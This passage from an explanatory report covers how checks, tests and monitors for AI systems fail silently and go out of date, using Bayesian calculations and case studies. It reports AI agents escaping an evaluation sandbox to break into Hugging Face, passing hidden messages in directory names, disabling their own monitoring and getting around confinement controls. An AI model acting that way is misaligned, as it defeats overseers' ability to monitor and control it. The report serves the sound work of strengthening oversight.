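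Nevertheless, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted the cars' use of freeways on 11 November 2026. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. The DMV called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety and noted that they had continued despite an earlier restriction and the corrective steps that followed similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

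The injury-crash rate could hardly have revealed this fault. Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted, so each drive through a closure counted as injury-free driving. The injury count would have been the same if the cars had recognised the closures and stayed out. The rate therefore provided almost no evidence about how the cars handled construction zones, although it was good evidence about injuries overall.

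Even injuries in construction zones might not have changed the average much. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*, reports that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, and construction closures make up a small part of any freeway. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers have one injury crash per million miles, that Waymo's cars have 82% fewer, and that 27,000 of the 270 million miles are in construction zones. If the cars were 100 times as dangerous there as the average human driver, they would cause about 2.7 extra injury crashes. The total would rise from 48.6 to about 51.3, and the headline reduction would fall from 82% to 81%.

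The average still matters a lot in deciding whether driverless cars should replace human drivers in general, and a regulator that looked only at alarming incidents might keep a safer kind of car off the road. But the DMV was deciding only about freeways where people were working, and for that it needed evidence from construction zones.

A company can reduce this problem by calculating separate averages for situations where harm would differ. If all three disclosures in the account-access test came from the 20 prompts written in Spanish, the rate for those prompts is 15%, even though the test as a whole passed. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they justify writing more Spanish prompts before the release.

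### Deciding in advance what would lower confidence

Before running a check, the company should write down which claim it bears on, what result would make people less confident in that claim, and what they would then do. The entries for three of the invented company's checks might look like this:

| Check and claim | Result that would lower confidence | What the company would do |
|---|---|---|
| Account-access test: customers cannot obtain each other's data | Six or more disclosures in 500 answers, or two in the same language | Block the update and have two people read all 500 answers |
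| Refund monitor: the assistant stays within its refund limit | Any refund above the limit during the one-day trial | Return the trial customers to the old version within an hour |
| Politeness score: the assistant is safe for distressed customers | Nobody can name one | Remove the score from the release decision |

If no politeness score would make anyone less confident that distressed customers are safe, a good score should not make them more confident. This follows from Bayes' rule, because the probabilities someone might assign after a test, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the probability they assigned before it. With the weak suite, 97.2% of updates pass and have an 18.5% chance of a defect, while 2.8% fail and have a 71% chance. The weighted average is 20%, the company's estimate before testing.

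Writing this down in advance matters because a failure gives people a reason to find fault with the test. Suppose the account-access test finds seven disclosures on the day of an important release, and someone objects that the prompts are unrealistic. The objection may be correct, but the prompts were just as unrealistic last week, when the test passed and everybody accepted the result. If the company discounts the failure for this reason, it has to discount the earlier passes too.

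The person who wrote a check may not be the best person to see how it could mislead. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The reviewers recommend working through an entire safety case to list its defeaters, the specific reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might fail. Two reviewers each took a separate branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work. Among other problems, the review found poorly defined terms and unresolved defeaters. A company could divide the work on its 40 checks in a similar way, with one engineer filling in the table and another looking for defects that would leave every result unchanged.

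### When the probabilities are guesses

Few companies know what share of their updates are defective, or what share of the defective ones would pass. A sceptic can fairly object that applying Bayes' rule to two guesses produces only another guess, which looks more precise than it is. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (2017), Rae and Alexander point out that using experts, combining several opinions and following a formal technique all make people more confident in a safety analysis, and they ask when expert judgements are valid.

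Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, propose getting the estimates from language models instead. They adapt the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates and revise them after seeing a summary of the others' answers. They say their version is reproducible and could be more transparent than asking human experts. But reproducible estimates can still be inaccurate, and models trained on similar text may share the same errors.

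A better response is to try a range of guesses and see whether the decision changes. Engineers call this sensitivity analysis. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, describe using it to find the parts of a safety case where more confidence would most improve confidence in the overall conclusion. For a single suite that passes 99% of sound systems, the calculation fits in a small table, which gives the chance of a defect after a pass:

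| Chance of a defect before the test | Suite passes 90% of defective systems | Suite passes 50% | Suite passes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 18.5% | 11.2% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 47.6% | 33.6% | 9.2% |

People who disagree about the starting chance can still agree that a pass from the weak suite is little evidence, because it barely changes the figure in any row of the 90% column. The share of sound systems that pass matters even less. If it were 95% instead of 99%, the 18.5% in the table would become 19.1%. Effort is best spent on estimating the share of defective systems that pass, which engineers can measure for some kinds of defect by planting known faults.

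A company can estimate the starting chance from its own history. If 10 of its last 50 updates turned out to have a serious defect, 20% is a reasonable first estimate, although it will be too low if any of the other 40 had a serious defect that nobody found.

The company can also work backwards from the risk it would accept. Suppose it wants at most a 5% chance of a serious defect after a pass. If it put the chance at 20% before testing, the suite must pass no more than about 21% of defective updates. If it put the chance at 10%, the suite can pass up to 47%. In the first case, the company can ask its engineers whether they believe the suite catches about four out of five serious defects. A manager who releases an update because it passed is already making an assumption about how many defects the suite catches, and engineers may find that easier to judge than whether the update is safe.

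Some dangers have no history to draw on and no realistic fault to plant. For example, nobody has a large collection of models known to have hidden objectives, so nobody can measure what share of them would pass a given suite. Reasonable estimates could range from 10% to almost 100%. If the chance that a model has a hidden objective was 20% before the test, a pass would leave it anywhere between 2.5% and 20%. A company that would release the model at 2.5% but not at 20% needs other evidence before releasing it.

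## Testing whether each check runs and can fail

These calculations assume that the suite is working. If its grading program breaks and accepts every answer, defective updates pass as often as sound ones, so a pass is no evidence that an update is sound. This is a silent failure, meaning that a check has stopped working but still shows a pass or no alarm. Nobody has a reason to investigate a broken check that shows a pass, whereas one that shows a fail holds up a release, so somebody repairs it.

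### How a check goes silent

Checks go silent in at least five ways. The invented company could meet all of them:

| What went wrong | Example | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The check never ran | The test script crashed, and the dashboard still shows last week's pass | Put a time on every result and turn old results grey |
| It ran on the wrong thing | The script tested a spare copy of the assistant that still used the old model | Record which version answered and compare it with the one awaiting release |
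| It lost its input | The grading program received 20 of the 500 answers, found no disclosures and reported 0% | Fail the check if fewer than 500 answers arrive |
| It cannot return a fail | An engineer typed the 1% threshold as "1", which the program reads as 100% | Give it a set of answers that ought to fail |
| It reports a command instead of a state | The dashboard shows the refund limit as "on" because someone sent the instruction to switch it on | Try to issue a refund above the limit |

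Many teams already use a heartbeat, a regular signal that a check has run. A heartbeat that includes the time, the version and the number of answers will expose a crashed script, an outdated copy or missing input. It won't expose the mistyped threshold, because that check runs on time, on the right version and with all 500 answers. To find that fault, someone has to give the check an input it should reject.

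Confirming that a check runs and can fail matters more for monitors than for tests, because a monitor normally has nothing to report. A refund monitor that has stopped receiving data shows zero alerts, just as a working one does on a quiet day.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

The best-known case of an indicator that showed a command instead of its result comes from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system and a relief valve correctly opened. The valve stuck open when the pressure fell, and the reactor lost cooling water through it for more than two hours. The operators believed the valve had closed, but a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent, as the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found.

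The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, says the instruments indicated that the valve was closed. The operators understood them that way, but the Commission describes the fault more exactly. The light correctly reported the signal to close the valve, so a technician who tested the bulb and the wiring would have found nothing wrong. To discover the problem, someone would have had to hold the valve open, send that signal, and watch the light.

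Other instruments gave signs of the leak, but the operators relied on the light instead. They also faced more than 100 alarms and could not suppress the unimportant ones. The light was only one cause of the accident. The operators also cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, because they feared the system was filling up. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the water running, even with the valve stuck open.

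Software dashboards have many indicators of this kind. "Rollback complete" may mean only that a program sent the instruction to restore the old version, and "monitoring enabled" may reflect only a line in a settings file. The company can get better evidence by asking the live assistant which version it is running, or by doing something the monitor should report.

### Two checks that missed the Equifax breach

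In 2017, attackers stole personal data from Equifax, an American company that compiles people's credit histories. *Data Protection*, a 2018 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how two of the company's checks failed to reveal the danger.

On 8 March 2017, a federal cybersecurity team publicised a flaw in Apache Struts, a widely used package for building web applications. Equifax sent the warning to its system administrators, but the mailing list was out of date and missed the people responsible for installing the fix. About a week later, the company scanned its network for the flaw but did not detect it on the website where people dispute errors in their credit reports, although that site was running the vulnerable software. Outsiders had already found the flaw there on 10 March with their own scan.

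Equifax could have tested whether its scan could detect the flaw by scanning a harmless server that ran the vulnerable software and had the same configuration as the dispute website.

Attackers began extracting data on 13 May. They started from three databases connected to the dispute website, found unencrypted passwords, and used them to reach 48 more databases. They ran about 9,000 queries and sent out the results in small amounts over encrypted connections so the theft looked like normal traffic.

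Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for this kind of activity. The device needed a valid digital certificate to inspect encrypted traffic, but the certificate had expired about ten months before the breach. After that, encrypted traffic passed through uninspected, so the device could not have raised an alarm about anything in it.

Equifax discovered the breach because someone checked whether its inspection was working. The attack lasted about 76 days. On 29 July, an administrator making routine checks of the company's equipment noticed the problem and replaced the certificate. Once inspection restarted, the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion.

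If Equifax had sent a harmless imitation of an attack through an encrypted connection every month, it would have discovered the expired certificate within a month of its expiry, about nine months before the thefts began. A heartbeat might not have helped, since the device could have been switched on and passing traffic the whole time. Working inspection might not have kept the attackers out, but it would have given Equifax a chance to notice them in May instead of July.

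### Runs that OpenAI did not monitor

A check that works can still fail to run where it is needed. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents taking the test were not supposed to have internet access, but some of them reached it. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI did not know about the breach for a week, and that its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

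OpenAI had monitors that examined its models' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated this monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, which were internal use of its most advanced models and its main runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It had not applied the monitoring to every run in which models used tools. OpenAI's technical report on the incident described the focus more narrowly, as internal coding work rather than research workloads. Neither description includes the evaluation from which the agents escaped.

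This gap came from a decision about where the risk lay, and the decision saved money. OpenAI now estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Such a gap is hard to see on a dashboard that gets its data from the monitors. If a company starts 1,000 runs in a month and its monitors cover 940 of them, a dashboard that lists monitored runs will show 940 out of 940 without an alert. To find the other 60, someone has to compare the monitors' records with a separate list of everything that ran, such as the records of the system that allocates computers.

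Other security tools did raise alarms, so missing coverage was only part of the problem. On 27 June, one of them detected agents probing OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to the same evaluation and found that agents were passing messages through an internal server meant for distributing software. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The server became unavailable on 4 July, and after an alert the next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the routes the agents had used, and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to reach the internet.

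The June alarm worked, but the people who received it let the run continue. A realistic test of a monitor should include how people respond to its alarm. For example, an engineer could start a harmless run that imitates an escape, without warning the people on call, and time how long they take to stop it. OpenAI's new rules set a standard for such a drill. Staff must pause any activity that a monitor flags as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

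OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in. OpenAI estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may well be right, but OpenAI expanded the system after learning what the agents had done, so an escape attempt its designers had never seen would be a harder test. OpenAI is also adding automated probers, programs that regularly test whether its controls work as intended.

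A system can also stop its own monitor from working. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes incidents in October 2026 in which OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. A company should therefore send its monitors' heartbeats to a system its agents cannot change.

### How often to test a check

Engineers have long used proof tests to find silent failures in equipment that rarely operates, such as emergency pumps and fire alarms. In a proof test, they make the equipment do its job and repair it if it doesn't. A simple formula shows how much time a check will spend broken for a given interval between tests.

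Suppose a check fails silently at a rate of λ times a year, and engineers test it every T years. Just after a test, they know that it works. At a time t after the test, the chance that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small. This chance grows steadily from zero to λT just before the next test, so its average is half of that:

average share of time broken ≈ λT/2

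If the check breaks once in ten years on average, λ is 0.1 per year. If it is tested once a year, it is broken about 0.1 × 1/2 = 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce T to 1/12 and the share to about 0.4%.

The approximation becomes too high when the interval is long. For a check that nobody tests for 30 years, it would give 150%, which is impossible. The exact average is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), which approaches 100% as the interval grows. Over five years without a test, λT is 0.5 and the exact average is about 21%, whereas the approximation gives 25%. The table shows the results for a check that fails once in ten years:

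| Time between tests | Average share of time broken | Chance that it is broken just before the next test |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| One month | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| One year | 5% | 10% |
| Five years (never tested) | 21% | 39% |

If each of the invented company's 40 checks fails on average once in ten years, about four break every year. With yearly tests, an average of two are broken at any time. If nobody tests them for five years, about 16 will be broken by the end, even though the dashboard may still be entirely green.

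The company can also use the test results to estimate the failure rate in the earlier formula for how often to inspect a check. If it tests all 40 checks every month for a year and finds four silent failures, the estimate is 4/40, or 0.1 failures per check per year. If it finds none, the rate could still be as high as about 3/40, or one failure per check every 13 years, at 95% confidence.

The formula assumes that failures happen at random, but many have a predictable cause. The Equifax certificate had an expiry date, so a calendar reminder would have been enough. Checks also tend to break when someone changes the system around them. For example, after engineers change the format of the assistant's answers, they should test the grading program immediately instead of waiting for the monthly test.

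A further assumption is that the test reveals every way the check can break. Suppose a monthly test reveals only 70% of silent failures. The other 30% build up as if nobody were testing, and over five years the check is broken about 7% of the time on average. Testing weekly instead of monthly would barely change that figure, so the company would gain more from improving the test than from running it more often.

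Three Mile Island also had safeguards that had deteriorated without anyone noticing. Charcoal filters in two of the plant's buildings were supposed to trap radioactive iodine. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that they did not perform as designed, apparently because improper use before the accident had reduced their capacity. The regulator had waived the required test of the filters in one building and had never required a test in the other.

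### Planting faults to measure what a check catches

A single bad input shows that a check can fail, but engineers need to plant a variety of faults to estimate how many it catches. They can use seeded faults here in the same way as they were used earlier to measure reviewers' attention.

The invented company could make 20 copies of its assistant and put a different fault in each. One copy might accept a surname as proof of identity, and another might carry one customer's records over into the next customer's conversation. The engineers would keep these copies away from customers and run the account-access test on each. If 14 of the 20 copies fail, the test's detection rate is 70%.

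Writing 20 answers that contain disclosures and inserting them into the grading program's input would take less work, but it would test only the grading. The program might catch all 20 even if none of the test's 500 prompts could get a disclosure from a faulty assistant.

Twenty seeded faults give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. A common way to calculate a 95% interval is to add two catches and two misses to the results, which gives 16 out of 24, or 0.667. The standard error is √(0.667 × 0.333/24), or about 0.096, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. This puts the true rate between roughly 48% and 86%, if the seeded faults are a fair sample of the faults that matter.

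This range can affect the release decision. Suppose the company's whole suite catches 14 of 20 seeded defects. With the same 20% starting chance and 99% pass rate for sound updates as before, the estimated chance of a defect after a pass is 7%, but it could be from about 3% to 12%. A company that accepts at most 5% cannot tell whether its suite is good enough. If the suite caught 140 of 200 seeded defects, the interval for its detection rate would narrow to between 63% and 76%. The company would then know that the suite misses too many defects, because it needs a detection rate of about 79% to reach 5%.

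A check that misses one fault in seven still has about a 5% chance of catching all 20 faults in a test, so a perfect score doesn't prove that a check catches every fault.

Programmers can seed faults automatically with mutation testing. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than" or deleting a line. The tool then runs the program's tests on each mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant, and if they all pass, the mutant has survived. Some changes make no difference to what the program does, so no test could catch them, and engineers try to leave these mutants out of the count. If a tool makes 100 mutants, 10 of them behave the same as the original program, and the tests kill 63 of the other 90, the mutation score is 63/90, or 70%.

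The 27 survivors are often more useful than the score, because each one identifies a specific change that the tests don't detect. The pipeline's own code is a good place to start. For example, the account-access check should block a release at six disclosures in 500 answers. If a mutation changes the six to 60 and every test still passes, the tests don't cover whether the check blocks a release at six. The engineers can fix this in a few minutes by adding a test that gives the check a result with six disclosures and confirms that it blocks the release.

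Mutation testing is harder to apply to the language model itself, because a small change to one of its billions of learned numbers will usually have no visible effect. Engineers can instead mutate the parts around the model, such as its standing instructions, its permission to use tools, and the program that grades it. They can also train a fault into a copy of the model, though this costs more.

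### Faults that nobody thought to plant

One objection is that people can plant only the faults they can imagine. The engineer who wrote the account-access test probably had certain faults in mind, and if the same engineer chooses the seeded faults, the test will tend to catch them. Suppose half of the real faults resemble the seeded ones. If the test catches 70% of those and 10% of the others, it catches 40% of real faults overall.

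The same problem affects estimates of how many faults remain, which depend on real faults being as easy to find as seeded ones. Suppose a round of testing finds 14 of 20 seeded faults and seven real ones. If it also found 70% of the real faults, there are ten in total and three are still undiscovered. There could be many more than three left if real faults are harder to find than seeded ones.

Real failures can be very different from the ones a tester would plant. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents communicated by creating directories on the software server and writing messages in the directory names. Before the incident, someone testing the monitors would more likely have had a single agent try to open a forbidden website. The monitors could have caught that every time and still missed a group of agents exchanging messages.

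Mutation testing partly answers the objection, because the tool makes changes mechanically, including ones no engineer would have thought of. However, it can change only existing code. If nobody wrote code to handle customers who share an account, the tool has nothing to mutate, and the mutation score will not reveal the omission.

Having someone other than the check's author choose the faults should help, and so should copying faults that have already happened. Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also misread the situation and interfered with the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at only 9% power and there were no serious consequences. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators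 should do if it happened again. A drill at Three Mile Island could have copied the stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

A company can base some seeded faults on customers' complaints and on past incidents, both its own and those that other companies publish, and score them separately from the faults it invents. If the account-access test catches 14 of 20 invented faults but only 3 of 10 recreated from incidents, the invented ones are probably too easy. The lower figure may understate how well the test catches real faults, though, because a company's past incidents come disproportionately from faults that its checks missed.

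The objection is a good reason to distrust a high score, but the company still has to act on a low one. If a test misses six faults that its own author planted, the company has six gaps to close, even if there are other faults that nobody imagined.

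## Comparing the test suite with the risks that exist now

A check can miss new risks even if it runs on time and on the right version and catches every fault that engineers plant. Suppose, as before, that the invented company wrote its 34 tests in January and let the assistant issue refunds in March. In June the assistant also began working through long lists of requests without stopping to ask the customer. If nobody has changed the tests since January, they cover neither ability.

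### How a suite goes out of date

New abilities are the easiest cause to notice, because engineers usually know when they connect a tool or install a stronger model. Even then, they may not know everything the stronger model can do.

A test suite can also go out of date when people start using the system differently, even if the system stays the same. Suppose again that all three disclosures in the account-access test came from its 20 Spanish prompts, and that Spanish was as rare among customers in January as it was in the test. If 30% of customers' attempts are now in Spanish, and the assistant still discloses something in 15% of them, the real rate is 0.30 × 15%, or 4.5%, which is more than four times the company's threshold.

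New hazards can also come from outside the system, such as when fraudsters invent a new trick or a government adds names to a list of people whom banks may not serve. These events don't trigger a pipeline that runs only when engineers change something.

Finally, a test can saturate, meaning systems score so high on it that the scores no longer distinguish them or rule out a danger. A saturated test still produces scores, so it is easy to mistake for a useful one.

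### A model that outlasted its tests

OpenAI trained a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods, and in 2026 let some of its staff use it under monitoring. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they met a restriction. This one often kept trying, and it sometimes got around controls meant to confine it. In one case, it searched for about an hour before finding a way around them. In other cases, each step looked acceptable by itself, but nobody would have approved the outcome.

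Short tests can miss failures that are likely in long tasks. Suppose a model takes an unwanted action at random in one of every 1,000 steps. In a ten-step test task, the chance of at least one such action is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. A suite of 100 such tasks would produce about one bad run on average and might well pass. In a 1,000-step task, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The true figure for long tasks could be higher, because OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs.

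OpenAI paused the model's internal use. It wrote new evaluations based on the failures it had seen and trained the model to retain instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that examines a whole run instead of single actions and can pause the run and alert the user.

OpenAI tested these safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Replays are a weaker test than they may seem because the model does not always repeat its behaviour, which OpenAI attributes partly to randomness and partly to imperfect reconstruction. If the safeguards catch nothing in a replay, the model may only have behaved well that time.

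OpenAI then restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. That record covers staff use of the model. It doesn't cover tests, and it was during a test that agents broke into Hugging Face the week before OpenAI published its account.

OpenAI concluded that no fixed test suite can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer also needs limited releases, monitoring and the ability to pause. In this case, the limited release exposed the failures while few people were using the model. Still, the general gap in the tests was probably foreseeable, because a company that trains a model to work for days can check, before anyone uses it, whether any of its tests lasts that long.

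### When a test saturates

Test designers often use a model called item response theory, which gives the chance p that a system passes a test question as:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability and b is the question's difficulty. One question gives p(1 − p) units of information about θ, where p is the probability that the system passes it. A question that the system passes half the time gives 0.25 units, and one that it passes 99% of the time gives about 0.01. About 25 of the easy questions therefore give as much information as one well-matched question.

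Saturation has different implications for safety depending on whether a high score is good or bad. If an assistant refuses all 500 harmful requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. The test can still catch a sudden decline, but it cannot distinguish a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 0.001%. On a test of a dangerous ability, a low score is reassuring. Once a model scores above the danger line, the test can no longer support a claim that the model lacks the ability. The high score doesn't prove that the model has the ability either, because most tests are easier than the real task.

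Anthropic ran into this problem in February 2026, when it had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, a threshold in its safety policy. According to the model's system card (the developer's published report on its tests and risks), quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model had saturated most of the automated tests for this ability. In one test, the model had to make a piece of code run faster. A 300-fold speed-up represented 40 hours of expert work, and the model reached 427-fold with an experimental setup.

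Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. It reported that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. It also admitted that it was in a "gray zone" where the ability was difficult to rule out.

The first round of answers had been less clear. Eleven people said that such a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the latter five and reported that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

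METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and the headline result would still have been that none of them believed the threshold had been met.

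The follow-up could also have biased the result toward reassurance, because it covered only the five people who had given worrying answers. If a fifth of all the first answers were mistakes, the follow-up would correct the one mistake among those five but miss about two among the 11 reassuring answers. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it had received only summaries of the conversations. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not say.

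METR also objected that the survey's title named the threshold the survey was helping to rule out, and that the most important question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Because of its earlier experiments on programmers' productivity, METR doubted that people accurately judge AI's effect on their own work. It added that even a model that cannot replace researchers might speed them up enough to be dangerous.

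METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from this model was very low. METR based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. So Anthropic seems to have reached the right conclusion from evidence that could not support it. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "below 1%". It also suggested tracking measures that might change earlier, such as how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power.

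### What Anthropic used instead

By September, Anthropic had stopped running the saturated tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, says that the most significant factor in judging that the model could not replace Anthropic's staff was their daily use of it.

Anthropic had also built a harder test called CoBench. A model is given the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored less. CoBench improves on the survey because models can still score higher on it and Anthropic has named a score that would change its mind. But Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, even though staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful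 for this kind of work.

Anthropic's policy sets a second threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The company looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI and did not find one, but it warned that its indicators lag behind events. It was less confident than in earlier reports that the risk was low, because its most concrete tests had saturated and it saw early signs of acceleration.

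METR published its own estimate in November, after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

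Anthropic again decided that its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes that decision and cites METR's central estimate of about 1.9 times. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, it has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7, which is below two, but the upper end of METR's range is well above two. The estimate also concerns well-defined tasks, while the threshold concerns AI progress as a whole. The measurement is too imprecise to show which side is right.

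METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

Anthropic's tests saturated because its models improved quickly, and the company said so openly. Other organisations have let their checks go out of date through neglect, and two banks are unusually well-documented examples.

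### TD Bank and the payments it did not watch

Banks use automated monitoring to find money laundering. The software checks transactions against rules, called scenarios, and raises an alert when a transaction fits one. Analysts then review the alerts.

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to breaking anti-money-laundering laws. The Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024), acknowledges that parts of the bank's compliance programme looked adequate on paper. It had a qualified officer in charge, written policies and about 40 monitoring scenarios. But between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transactions. These were worth more than $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value.

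Many of those transactions carried little risk, and a bank can reasonably monitor some kinds of payment less than others. But TD Bank had decided by about 2011 what to leave out, and it never systematically reviewed that decision. From 2014 to late 2022 it added no monitoring scenarios and removed at least nine. In 2011 it had switched off several scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to recalibrate them, but it left them off for 11 years. Two money-laundering networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions that those scenarios might have flagged.

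TD Bank's handling of Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, shows how a check can cover a hazard in name only. The bank began offering Zelle in April 2017 but did not monitor it until March 2020. That August, it added Zelle payments to two existing scenarios designed for wire transfers, which raised an alert when a personal customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. Because Zelle limited personal customers to $10,000 in 30 days, a launderer would have had to send more than 90% of the month's allowance within five days to trigger an alert by sending money. In July 2021, executives told the bank's regulator that the bank was conducting "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle.

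The bank also monitored transfers to an especially risky group of countries, using a list it had not updated since 2013. It had a newer list of high-risk countries but did not use it for this purpose. Between 2018 and 2022, it tested the alert thresholds of only one scenario.

Employees noticed many of these gaps and repeatedly proposed new scenarios. Managers postponed or rejected the proposals, often because of cost, since the bank expected every department's budget to stay flat. In 2013 a regulator had told the bank to write procedures for developing new scenarios when its risks changed. Seven years later, the bank's internal auditors found that it still had no document stating what should trigger a new scenario. According to the Department of Justice, three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023, and the bank and its parent company agreed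 to pay $1.8 billion in penalties.

### Starling Bank and 39 names out of 3,088

British banks must not deal with people under financial sanctions, whose names appear on a government list. The online bank Starling compared its customers with this list automatically. In January 2023 it found that its software had produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers since 1 July 2022. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the British financial regulator, explains that a configuration error dating from July 2017 had limited the comparison to listed people with British citizenship or residence, who made up 39 of the 3,088 people on the list, or 1.3%.

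The check was incomplete from the start, but the gap mattered more as the bank grew. Between 2017 and 2023, Starling went from about 43,000 customers to 3.6 million, and its incoming payments from abroad rose from 385 to more than a million. The bank still rated its sanctions risk as low. It compared customers with the sanctions list only once every 14 days, an interval it had kept from when it was small, so a newly sanctioned customer could keep using an account for up to two weeks.

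Starling had no procedure for testing the screening and did not track the number of alerts. Doing either would probably have exposed the problem. A bank with millions of customers should expect some false matches with 3,088 names, so seven months without an alert was a warning. When Starling corrected the error and screened its 3.5 million active customers again, it got about 48,000 alerts, and at least one sanctioned person had opened an account.

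The FCA had seen part of the problem by March 2021, when it told Starling that the bank's policy promised screening against several countries' lists but the bank screened only against people with known links to Britain. Starling took almost two years to fix the configuration. In 2024 the FCA fined it £29 million for the inadequate screening and for opening accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to.

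Starling could have found the gap by comparing the number of names its software used with the number on the official list. An AI company can make similar comparisons, for example between the number of tools its assistant can use and the number its tests cover.

### Matching hazards to tests

A hazard table makes that comparison for the whole suite. The person who fills it in should start from the system's current abilities and uses, because someone who starts from the tests will mostly list hazards that already have one. For the invented company, the sources would include the assistant's list of permissions, a sample of recent conversations, customers' complaints, and incidents that other companies have published. Four rows of the table might look like this in July:

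| Hazard | Checks that could reveal it | What those checks miss | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer obtains somebody else's data | Account-access test | Most Spanish conversations, since only 20 prompts are in Spanish | 30 September |
| A fraudster collects many small refunds | Refund monitor | Refunds below the limit | Overdue since June |
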